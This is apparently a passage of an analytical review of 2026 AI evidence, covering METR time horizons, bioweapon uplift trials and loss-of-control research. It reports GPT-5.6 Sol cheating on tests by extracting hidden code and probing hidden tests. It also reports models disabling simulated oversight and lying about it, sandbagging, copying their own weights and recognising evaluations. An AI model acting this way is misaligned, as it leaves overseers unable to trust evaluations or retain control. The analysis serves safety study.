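The 80% horizon is closer to what an employer would care about, and it depends heavily on the slope, *β*. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 3 hours if *β* is 1, but only about 71 minutes if *β* is 0.6.

A model's 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. When METR changed the model's results to count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a pass, the horizon fell to about 9 hours. Perfect scores on easy tasks make the fitted curve steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon and raises the 80% horizon. This doesn't necessarily make the horizon a bad measure, but it shows how much the result at the upper end depends on the shape of the curve.

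A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about 12 hours, not, as some people assume, to the time the AI works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the running list of its results, the human times are closest to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and someone who knows the code would be quicker. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, not as one long task.

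### From 30 minutes to 58 hours

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could complete 30-minute software tasks with 80% reliability. (Elsewhere in the same chapter the figure is 25 minutes, or 20 to 30.) The length had doubled about every seven months for six years. With *m* as the number of months after the end of 2025, continuing the trend gives

task length = 30 minutes × 2^(*m*/7).

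The result is about 5.4 hours at the end of 2027 and about 58 hours, or just over seven working days, at the start of 2030. This agrees with the edition's description of tasks lasting several hours and then several days.

But the seven-month figure is an average since 2019, and progress was faster towards the end of that period. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time is 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Those figures are for the 50% horizon, but METR finds very similar trends at 80%. Starting from the same 30 minutes, they lead to very different places:

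| Doubling time | Period behind it | End of 2027 | Start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Since 2019 | 5.4 hours | 58 hours |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | 24 hours | about 1,100 hours |
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 147 hours | about 44,000 hours |

The last figure is about 22 years of full-time work. It mostly shows that a small change in doubling time makes a very large difference after four years, and it should not be taken seriously as a forecast.

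Results in 2026 were well ahead of the seven-month trend. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its list, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The trend gives about 46 minutes for that date and doesn't reach 3 hours 6 minutes until the summer of 2027. Even doubling every 89 days would give only about 80 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee wrote that the seven-month trend pointed to a 50% horizon of somewhat under 20 hours at the end of 2026. She already found her own forecasts from a month earlier "much too conservative".

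Some of this lead comes from changes in the measurement. The 2026 edition's 30-minute figure came from METR's original suite of 170 tasks. On 29 January 2026, five days before the edition came out, METR replaced it with a suite of 228. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose, so the trend became steeper even though the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

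Then in March METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, a penalty term that had made all the curves too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but generally raised the 80% horizons, which adds to the apparent jump between the 30 minutes and Mythos's 3 hours. These changes probably don't explain a fourfold gap, but they make it impossible to say how much of the gap is real progress.

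A more serious problem is that models are approaching the limit of what the suite can measure. None of its tasks takes longer than 30 hours, and of the 31 that take at least eight, people have completed only five under timed conditions. The lengths of the others are estimates, and METR found that one in five estimates is likely to be wrong by more than a factor of four. The results also depend heavily on which tasks are included. Without the publicly available ones, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to about 7, mostly because it did very well on a handful of machine learning problems. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them.) Since May, METR has warned that results above 16 hours are unreliable, so the current suite can't confirm the prediction of 58 hours in 2030.

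Nor is there a second measurement to compare with METR's. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its values directly from METR's analysis.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the three answers

A different problem arose in the series in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated in the same setup. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

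The 50% horizon then depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

No rule for scoring cheating is obviously right. Counting it as failure treats the model as unable to do a task it might have solved honestly if it hadn't found a shorter route. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out discards evidence from several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model, because Sol cheated on them. The upper end of the interval is then more than five years of full-time work.

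METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out that under the standard rule, Sol is roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. By that measure, progress seems to have paused. If cheating counts as success, Sol's horizon is more than 20 times that of Opus 4.6, after about four months. Whether the data show the kind of leap at issue in the evidence dilemma therefore depends on how cheating is counted.

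METR concluded that Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models, based on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in capabilities. That judgement is sensible, but METR relied partly on the trend to interpret a result that should have tested it. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the post before publication, although METR writes that this didn't change its conclusions.

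The standard rule at least helps continuity by treating all models alike. But if models differ in how often they cheat, the horizon partly measures honesty. The wording of a task can also affect how much a model cheats, so even a small edit to the instructions may now change the result. The series also has gaps because METR has limited capacity. METR lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a published horizon.

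### The OECD scenarios and the mathematics forecast

Because trends can break, the 2026 edition also includes four scenarios for 2030 that the OECD developed in collaboration with the Report.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but makes errors and needs a lot of support | Passenger aircraft speed, which levelled off after 1960 |
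| Progress slows | A useful assistant with good structured reasoning and some memory, but no robust ability to learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery after its golden era |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that does many digital tasks that take people up to a month | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people in cognitive work and sets about broad goals on its own | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

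Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible but assign them no probabilities. They describe how AI would develop in each one as well as where it would end up. In the first, progress hits fundamental limits after 2025, perhaps because investment falls or larger training runs stop producing gains. In the fourth, AI increasingly contributes to its own development.

The scenarios are about 2030, so results from 2026 can't show which is right, but they can make some look less likely. The first already looks less likely, because AI agents in early 2026 could do software tasks that take people hours. The 50% horizon also rose from 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which doesn't look like a plateau, even with wide error bars. A stall could still begin in 2027, but it would start from a higher level than the first scenario describes.

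In task length, the third scenario is close to the seven-month trend, which reaches a working month (about 160 hours) at 80% reliability in late 2030. The Mythos result was ahead of the trend, so by task length alone it points to something between the third and fourth scenarios. But the scenarios also differ in whether AI can learn on the job, keep useful memories, deal with people and handle physical work. The Report has no regular measure of any of these, and an AI could well complete month-long METR tasks while still fitting the second scenario in other respects.

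Forecasts with a number and a date are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, asked about FrontierMath, a math benchmark. Experts gave a 50% chance that AI models would solve 55% of its undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. At the time, GPT-5 scored about 25% on it.

In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. The forecast was about easier problems, so this score doesn't strictly resolve it. But a model that solves nearly all the hardest problems has very probably passed 75% on the easier ones, more than three years before the experts' date. The experts gave even odds, so one miss doesn't prove that they were badly calibrated, but it suggests that they underestimated progress in mathematics, where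 answers are easy to check and AI has improved fastest.

The benchmark also changed in the meantime. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) came with an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Scores from before and after June 2026 therefore need a note when they are shown together.

The institute also asked how likely AI was to soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six from 2018 to 2024, a question more central to the evidence dilemma. AI experts gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters, people with a strong record of general forecasting, gave 8%. Forecasters raised their estimates to 18% if AI does better than human researchers on month-long projects. So they saw automated research as a reason to expect faster progress, but still thought a speed-up that large was unlikely. These forecasts can't be scored yet, and it isn't clear which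 of the Report's numbers would be used to score them, since AI systems reach the top scores on benchmarks and can complete tasks longer than the tests can measure.

### The evaluation gap

Benchmark scores and time horizons both describe performance on tests, so what they tell policymakers depends on the size of the evaluation gap.

Part of the gap comes from faulty testing. Models may have seen the questions during training, and most developers don't track or disclose this. Small changes to a question can also affect results more than they should. When researchers added obviously irrelevant sentences to simple mathematics problems, the accuracy of an early version of o1 fell by 17.5%.

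The larger part comes from the tasks themselves. A benchmark needs clear instructions and an answer that a computer can check, and much real work has neither. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI agent whose code worked but still needed considerable human work on its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when it used automatic scoring. The 80% horizon has the same limitation, since it measures success on tidy tasks. It also allows one failure in five, which is too many for an assistant to work unsupervised in many jobs.

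In one trial, experienced programmers believed that AI was making them more productive, but it slowed them down by 19% on complex coding tasks. Other studies in the same edition found that programmers with AI assistants finished certain tasks 20–30% faster, and the 2025 edition reported gains of between 8% and 56% for an early coding assistant, especially among less experienced people. These results don't necessarily conflict, because experienced programmers who know their code have less to gain, and checking an AI's suggestions takes time. But the trial participants' mistake about their own productivity is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI helps them.

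The gap between test scores and real-world performance varies, and tests can also understate what a model can do. A review of 16 techniques for improving models after their initial training found that they typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, yet helped about as much as five times more training compute would have. A model can therefore become more capable after its tests are over. Some models can also detect when they are being tested. The main danger is overestimating a model when judging its everyday usefulness, but underestimating it when judging dangerous skills.

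The 19% figure is also out of date, because it came from AI tools of early 2025. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a follow-up in which newer models seemed to speed programmers up, though METR couldn't say by how much. Some programmers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to make that work faster, so the raw data probably understate the benefit. Others now run several agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long each task takes. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable and is looking for other ways to measure the effect.

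## Biological and chemical weapons: warning signs without an observed attack

If a test exaggerates how useful AI is to programmers, their everyday work will eventually reveal the error, but there is no such check for biological and chemical weapons. No edition of the Report documents an attack in which AI made a difference, and nobody wants to wait for one. Policy therefore has to rest almost wholly on early warning signs, mainly scores on knowledge tests, trials in which volunteers do harmless stand-in tasks, and the precautions that AI companies take in response.

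### The signals, edition by edition

When the interim report came out in May 2024, AI models' laboratory plans were not significantly better than plans people put together from the internet. But by the 2025 edition, graders preferred laboratory instructions from OpenAI's o1 to those of people with a PhD 80% of the time, up from 55% for GPT-4. On one set of weapons-related questions, o1 scored 80%, compared with 15% for a model OpenAI had released four months earlier. OpenAI concluded that o1 could meaningfully help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and raised its assessment of biological risk from "low" to "medium".

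OpenAI did not assess whether o1 was useful to novices. By January 2025, no one had published a test of how well novices work in a laboratory with help from AI, so the evidence was about written plans and people who already had relevant training.

During 2025 the companies turned their attention to whether their models could help novices create biological weapons. The First Key Update describes three decisions. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its "AI Safety Level 3", which means stronger security against theft of the model and restrictions on help with weapons. OpenAI applied its "High capability" safeguards to ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The Second Key Update says all three companies' tests "could not rule out" that the models could help someone create biological weapons.

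The summary slightly oversimplifies the three companies' results, which are of two kinds. Anthropic and OpenAI said that they lacked definitive evidence either way. Google DeepMind reported that its model had reached an early-warning level, which is a positive finding about a lower threshold.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues added a chart of AI models' test scores as a percentage of expert scores. The best models scored close to or above the expert level on several tests. All the data in the chart came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but a study from outside the companies had a similar result, with OpenAI's o3 doing better than 94% of experts at finding faults in virology laboratory procedures.

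### "Could not rule out" and "found"

Suppose a company decides that it can't accept a model that doubles a novice's chance of success. A trial will estimate how many times the model multiplies that chance, with a range around the estimate. If the whole range lies above two, the company has found that the model exceeds its limit, and if the whole range lies below two, it has ruled that out. If the range includes two, the company can't tell either way, and a cautious one may add safeguards anyway.

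A small or badly designed trial gives a wide range, so it will often be inconclusive, whatever the model can do. A finding of "could not rule out" therefore partly reflects the quality of the test.

Most company tests are sets of questions, not trials, but the logic is similar. A developer can argue that a model that fails the questions lacks the knowledge to be of much help. Passing removes that argument but doesn't prove that the model would help a real person do anything. Claude Opus 4 seems to have been in this position. Anthropic later said that better test results meant the company "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic science or engineering background.

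In 2025, an old reassurance no longer held. That may well be a good reason for safeguards, but it is a weaker claim than "AI helps novices make weapons", though people can easily shorten it to that.

### From a test score to an attack

A model that scores well on a virology test can contribute to an attack only if someone wants to carry one out. That person would also have to ask the model useful questions, notice when an answer is wrong, do delicate work by hand, obtain the equipment and materials, and get all the steps to work together.

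Until 2026 almost all the public evidence was about knowledge and planning. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, listed only Anthropic as having run a controlled trial of how much its model helps people in this field. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

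The 2026 edition appears to describe the same trial, calling it a "real-world uplift study" in which AI gave substantial help. "Real-world" is too strong a term for a trial that ended with a document. Earlier studies had found small effects or none, but they too had few, possibly unrepresentative participants, and they used older models.

Practical skill is harder to study, partly for legal reasons. Testing AI on actual weapons work may break national security laws or the treaties that ban such weapons, so researchers use harmless procedures that need similar skills. How well the results apply to weapons work is a matter of judgement. These experiments normally don't test whether someone could obtain the materials.

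Laboratory trials can't measure intent. Some relevant information, especially about how states use AI, is classified, and companies withhold certain test results because publishing them might be dangerous. Governments may therefore know more than the Report can cite, and outsiders can't tell whether the missing evidence is more or less alarming than the public evidence. Chemical risks have also been tested less than biological ones, so a statement about "biological and chemical risk" usually rests mostly on evidence about biology.

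Tests don't even define "novice" the same way. The 2025 edition noted that some use the word for members of the public and others for people with a degree in a specific field, so two companies that report on novices may be describing quite different people.

### The randomised trial by Hong and colleagues

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) was published on 18 February 2026, two weeks after the 2026 edition. It reports the first large trial of novices doing physical laboratory work with AI, probably the trial that the edition had mentioned as awaiting results. Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry consortium, funded the trial and advised on its design but had no authority over it.

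The researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. All participants first had four hours of training in how to use AI.

For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together represented the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the samples didn't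 know which group each one came from.

Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, the share of people who completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed them.

| Outcome | AI group | Internet group | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main measure) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
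| Three core tasks, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

A ratio above 1 means that the AI group did better. (That 2.62 appears twice is a coincidence.)

In the main result, the two groups differed by one person. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its rate would have been 7.8%, and the main finding would have been that AI helps. The interval runs from a quarter of the internet group's success rate to more than two and a half times that rate, so the result is consistent with AI being either a harmful distraction or a considerable benefit.

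The pooled estimates come from a statistical model that combines results from all five tasks. They use more of the data and give a probability of about 85% that AI helps with a typical task. But Hong and colleagues added this analysis afterwards, because so few people had finished the tasks, and it deserves less weight than a measure chosen in advance.

Other results also slightly favour AI. In the cell-growing task, which used human cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. When the researchers split four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI seems to have helped people start the tasks and get further through them, but without noticeably increasing the number who finished.

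Fewer participants completed the core tasks than expected, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its planners had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the tasks, and a separate panel of experts and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

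The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory. It treated the tasks separately instead of as one project, and some were simpler than their real equivalents. The trial is therefore a poor guide to whether a novice could complete a real project, with or without AI. But because participants worked alone for eight weeks, the result may understate what a determined group could do over a year. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate.

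### What the trial does to the earlier signals

The AI group had access to o3, which had outscored 94% of experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. It also had Claude Opus 4 from the start and GPT-5 from 7 August, two of the models for which developers had introduced precautions. The group's low completion rate therefore can't be explained by a lack of access to the models that caused the concern.

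The most likely explanation is that a test for experts doesn't measure how much AI helps novices. An expert can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, but the novices often couldn't, and in one task the models frequently gave them incorrect information. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because some skills are easier to learn by copying someone than by reading. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less.

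The participants' opinions also give reason to be cautious about softer evidence, such as people's impressions of how much AI helps. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The trial considerably weakens the inference that a model with a high score can make a novice capable. It weakens the case for the companies' decisions much less, because the companies never claimed that this inference had been proved. The intervals in the table include a doubling of a novice's chances, so if that is the unacceptable effect, even this trial "could not rule out" the danger. A tripling looks unlikely for the models of mid-2025.

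No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early October, so the best evidence on practical skill is more than a year old. The models have improved a great deal since.

### The developers' thresholds in 2026

The companies' own assessments have since become more worrying. Anthropic now uses two thresholds, described in *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of its policy. A model reaches "CB-1" if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons. "CB-2" concerns new weapons, for which the limiting factor is scarce expertise.

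In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the first threshold (*Section 2*, a summary of the model's evaluations). It treated Claude Opus 5 as a CB-1 model in July, and in September it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities (*System Card*, 2026). Anthropic now believes that the model could provide meaningful help, whereas in 2025 it could only say that it was unable to rule this out. No public laboratory trial has tested the newer claim.

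Anthropic says none of these models has crossed CB-2, but it is less confident than before. The June system card, *Claude Fable 5*, called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic held the same view "with some uncertainty".

The definition of CB-2 also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that it used to focus on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, but now requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and the company may always have read the rule this way, but the new version sounds harder to meet. Under the old one, significant help for well-resourced attackers would at least have raised the question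 of whether Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold. Comparing "CB-2 not crossed" between system cards therefore requires knowing which wording applied to each.

An independent assessment on LessWrong, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but finds weaknesses in the evidence. The decision may have depended on fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemical weapons. The reviewers also estimate that human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may be too low, making it look safer than it is. The Hong trial exposed the opposite error. Anthropic disclosed no third-party check of its biological and chemical assessment, though it arranged outside reviews for some other risks.

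According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. That rating applies only to hacking and is not a finding about biological risk.

### Was the precaution justified?

Those who think so can point out that the safeguards were fairly light and easy to reverse, and that the harm they guard against could be enormous. The companies added them when test results stopped being reassuring, which was about as late as they could act and still be taking a precaution. The 2026 assessments then moved in the direction the companies had feared. Vetted scientists can apply to use Mythos 5.1 with fewer biological restrictions, which reduces the burden on legitimate research.

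Sceptics can answer that the tests exaggerated the risk, because in the best experiment, models with expert-level scores produced no measurable gain in the outcome that mattered. The later CB-1 judgements come from the same kinds of evaluation, run by the same company, and harder questions are still no substitute for a laboratory test, even when the model has improved. On this reading, each new warning mainly shows that another test is no longer informative. Policymakers who take the warnings at face value may restrict research tools that medicine needs.

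Both readings seem partly right. The tests very probably overstated what a novice could do with AI in the summer of 2025, but the safeguards were a reasonable response to what the companies knew at the time. The sceptical reading relies on a trial of old models, so it gets weaker with each new generation. It would be much stronger if somebody repeated the trial with a 2026 model and got the same result.

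Whether or not the extra safeguards on released models were justified, they have been incomplete. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. This was a large exception, since about 50,000 people had access. The 133 million figure counts exchanges, not attempts at misuse.

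Company safeguards also don't reach models that anyone can download and modify. The 2026 edition cites a survey of 375 specialised biological AI tools, and only 3% of them had any safeguards. In another study, 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and most of those were fully open source. Bengio and colleagues therefore also list defences that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and improving surveillance of infectious disease.

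## Loss of control and models that recognise tests

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside of anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The series has also used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Unlike an attack with biological weapons, loss of control doesn't require a person who wants to cause harm, because an AI system could cause it through its own actions. Some experts think such a scenario could end in human extinction. The worry goes back to the founders of computing, including Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener.

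The condition about regaining control excludes nearly everything that goes wrong with AI today. If an assistant deletes the wrong files, nobody intended it, but the owner can stop it. The edition also sets aside "passive" loss of control, in which people gradually lose control by handing so many decisions to AI, without any system resisting them.

Active loss of control would require a system with capabilities that can undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. The opportunity depends on how critical the connected systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. An agent that can rent cloud computers has options that a customer service chatbot lacks, even if the same model runs both.

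### What the editions report

In 2025, loss of control was among the risks with "gradually emerging" evidence. Bengio's note on o3 named it as one of the risks that the new scores were relevant to.

In the First Key Update of October 2025, Bengio and colleagues described "a small number of studies" in which models recognised a test and gave answers that misled the evaluators about their capabilities or training objectives. Most of this evidence came from laboratories, and what it meant for ordinary use was very uncertain. Four months later, the 2026 edition reported that models "regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests", and warned that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

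The edition reported, however, that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. They showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at a level that would enable it. Agents lost track of long tasks and couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. This assessment depends on tests, which are less trustworthy if models can recognise them. A failed identity check is still fairly solid evidence, because it would mislead only if the model failed on purpose, but a low score for deception is weaker evidence.

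Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some sceptics argue that AI will never have the necessary capabilities, and others argue that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Those who worry think that even a modest chance deserves attention because the outcome could be so severe. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to different expectations about future capabilities, behaviour and deployment. Their section on the risk has no probabilities or survey results, so readers can't tell whether experts now disagree less than they did. The sceptics' argument about monitoring is much easier to check than the one about capabilities, and evidence both for and against it appeared in 2026.

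### Seven precursor capabilities

The 2026 edition lists seven capabilities relevant to loss of control and notes that the list is incomplete. It defines them by what a system observably does and makes no assumption about consciousness.

| Capability | Why it might precede harm | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic capabilities (planning and acting alone) | Working around people's countermeasures would take long plans | The same skill makes an assistant useful, so it grows with or without any danger |
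| Deception | False beliefs in overseers delay their response | Researchers often set up the conflict that leads to it |
| Theory of mind (inferring what people believe and want) | Misleading people consistently means predicting what they will notice | A good tutor needs it too |
| Situational awareness, including test awareness | A model could behave well only under observation | A model may remark on a test and then act as it would have anyway |
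| Oversight evasion | It removes the means of noticing a problem | It can come from a misread instruction |
| Persuasion | People could be talked into granting access | Changing a volunteer's opinion is easier than getting security staff to break rules |
| Autonomous replication | Copies could survive a shutdown | It takes several steps, and current models fail at some |

Much of the evidence comes from situations researchers set up. When they told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and later made false statements about it. In other experiments, models scored lower on capability tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. One model copied to a new server what researchers had told it were its own code and weights (the numbers that training produces).

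Telling a model to succeed at all costs comes close to asking it to misbehave, so these results are little guide to how often a model would do the same unprompted. They do show that models are capable of the behaviour, and real users also give careless instructions. Bengio and colleagues also note that loss of control would require several of these capabilities to work together over a long period in the real world, which no laboratory study had shown.

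An AI system could develop a harmful propensity without anyone intending it. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at giving right answers. The feedback rewarded a proxy for the real goal. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It could still navigate but had learned the wrong goal, and the researchers could not have detected this from its training results.

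### How test awareness weakens other signals

Researchers usually detect test awareness by reading the chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model produces before its answer. The 2026 edition prints two samples from o3. In one, the model gets questions about dangerous knowledge and a warning that a high score may lead developers to remove that knowledge from it. The chain of thought mentions that this could be an alignment test and discusses whether to do badly on purpose. In the other, the tasks make no sense, and the chain of thought includes the correct guess that they test whether the model will mark them complete anyway.

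Unlike the other capabilities on the list, this one changes how to read the scores for the rest. Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its test runs as tests. The evaluator then measures

observed misbehaviour = *a* × (rate when aware) + (1 − *a*) × (rate when unaware).

With invented numbers, let the model misbehave in 10% of runs when it suspects nothing and in 2% when it recognises a test.

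| Share of runs recognised as tests | Misbehaviour the evaluator sees |
|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8% |
| 20.6% | 8.4% |
| 80% | 3.6% |

In ordinary use, where the model rarely suspects a test, the rate of misbehaviour would still be close to 10%, but someone who compared three generations of models this way would think it had fallen by almost two-thirds. If the model behaves worse when it recognises a test, the results would overstate misbehaviour in ordinary use.

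Capability tests have the same weakness. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic warned in its 2026 Risk Report that a model could "sandbag", or underperform during an assessment. It might do so on human instructions or, if misaligned, to improve its chances of release or reduce monitoring. Anthropic also thought its models might recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, so even *a* is uncertain.

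### The rise from 2% to 20.6%

The best-known figures on how test awareness develops come from a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The researchers followed one experimental run from o3's training, before any safety training. The run aimed to improve capabilities through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Over the run, the rate at which the model's reasoning referred to being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

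The design rules out safety training as the cause of this rise, although a model that has seen thousands of artificial moral dilemmas might well learn to recognise the next one. The likelier explanation is that working out how its answers will be graded helps a model earn rewards on ordinary problems too. If so, developers can't avoid test awareness simply by keeping safety tests out of training.

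It was still a single run of a single model, and later training may have changed the rate before o3's release. The figures also count only what the model wrote, so a tenfold increase in written suspicion doesn't mean that suspicion itself rose tenfold. Recognition could have been common from the start and only become more explicit, or it could have risen by more than the text shows.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined the same run six months later in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. "Metagaming" is their broader term for reasoning about rewards and oversight as well as tests. They pointed out that awareness of being in a test had already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, but they didn't treat it as a sign of bad intent. Metagaming "does not in itself cause harm", they write in a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Models may behave differently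 in graded episodes*. They found no case of a model taking on a misaligned persona, and successful reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored) stayed very low throughout the run. They study metagaming because a model would need it to get around monitoring.

The lab Neo Research found that Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 can also recognise safety tests, according to Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that such models had shown almost none of this ability a few months earlier, but were close to their American counterparts by June 2026. This fits the idea that test awareness develops with general capability, whoever trains the model.

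### Comparing tests with real use

An obvious way to check whether models behave differently in tests is to compare their behaviour in tests and in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes such a comparison, which two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published on 3 November 2026. They used six models and a safety test of whether a model respects warnings, and matched the test cases with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

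All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. People usually fear the opposite, that models will behave well in tests and badly in real use.

The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. Their success depended on what they inferred the test was for. When a model correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When a model identified it as a test of resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it treated the warning as one of the planted instructions.

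The matching was approximate, and the study covers one kind of behaviour in six models from one company. It shows that the size and direction of the error can depend on a guess, which makes it very hard to correct a score afterwards, but it doesn't show that test-aware models are safer than they look.

In real use, the model with the highest rate reasoned about being evaluated in nearly a quarter of cases. Such figures deserve more attention than they have had, because a model that mistakes real work for a test may also treat real consequences as pretend, and better tests would not fix that.

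*How we measure alignment* concluded that test awareness can lead OpenAI to overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour. Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the scores remained useful for ranking models. That is a reasonable defence of testing, but policymakers usually need to know how often a system will misbehave, which they can't learn from a ranking.

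One remedy is to build tests out of real work. OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations and has a new model continue them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026) found that models suspected a test about as rarely in these simulations as in real use. The method was also more accurate than a simple forecast based on the previous model in eight of the eleven categories of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by at least half. The result is encouraging, though eleven categories is a small sample.

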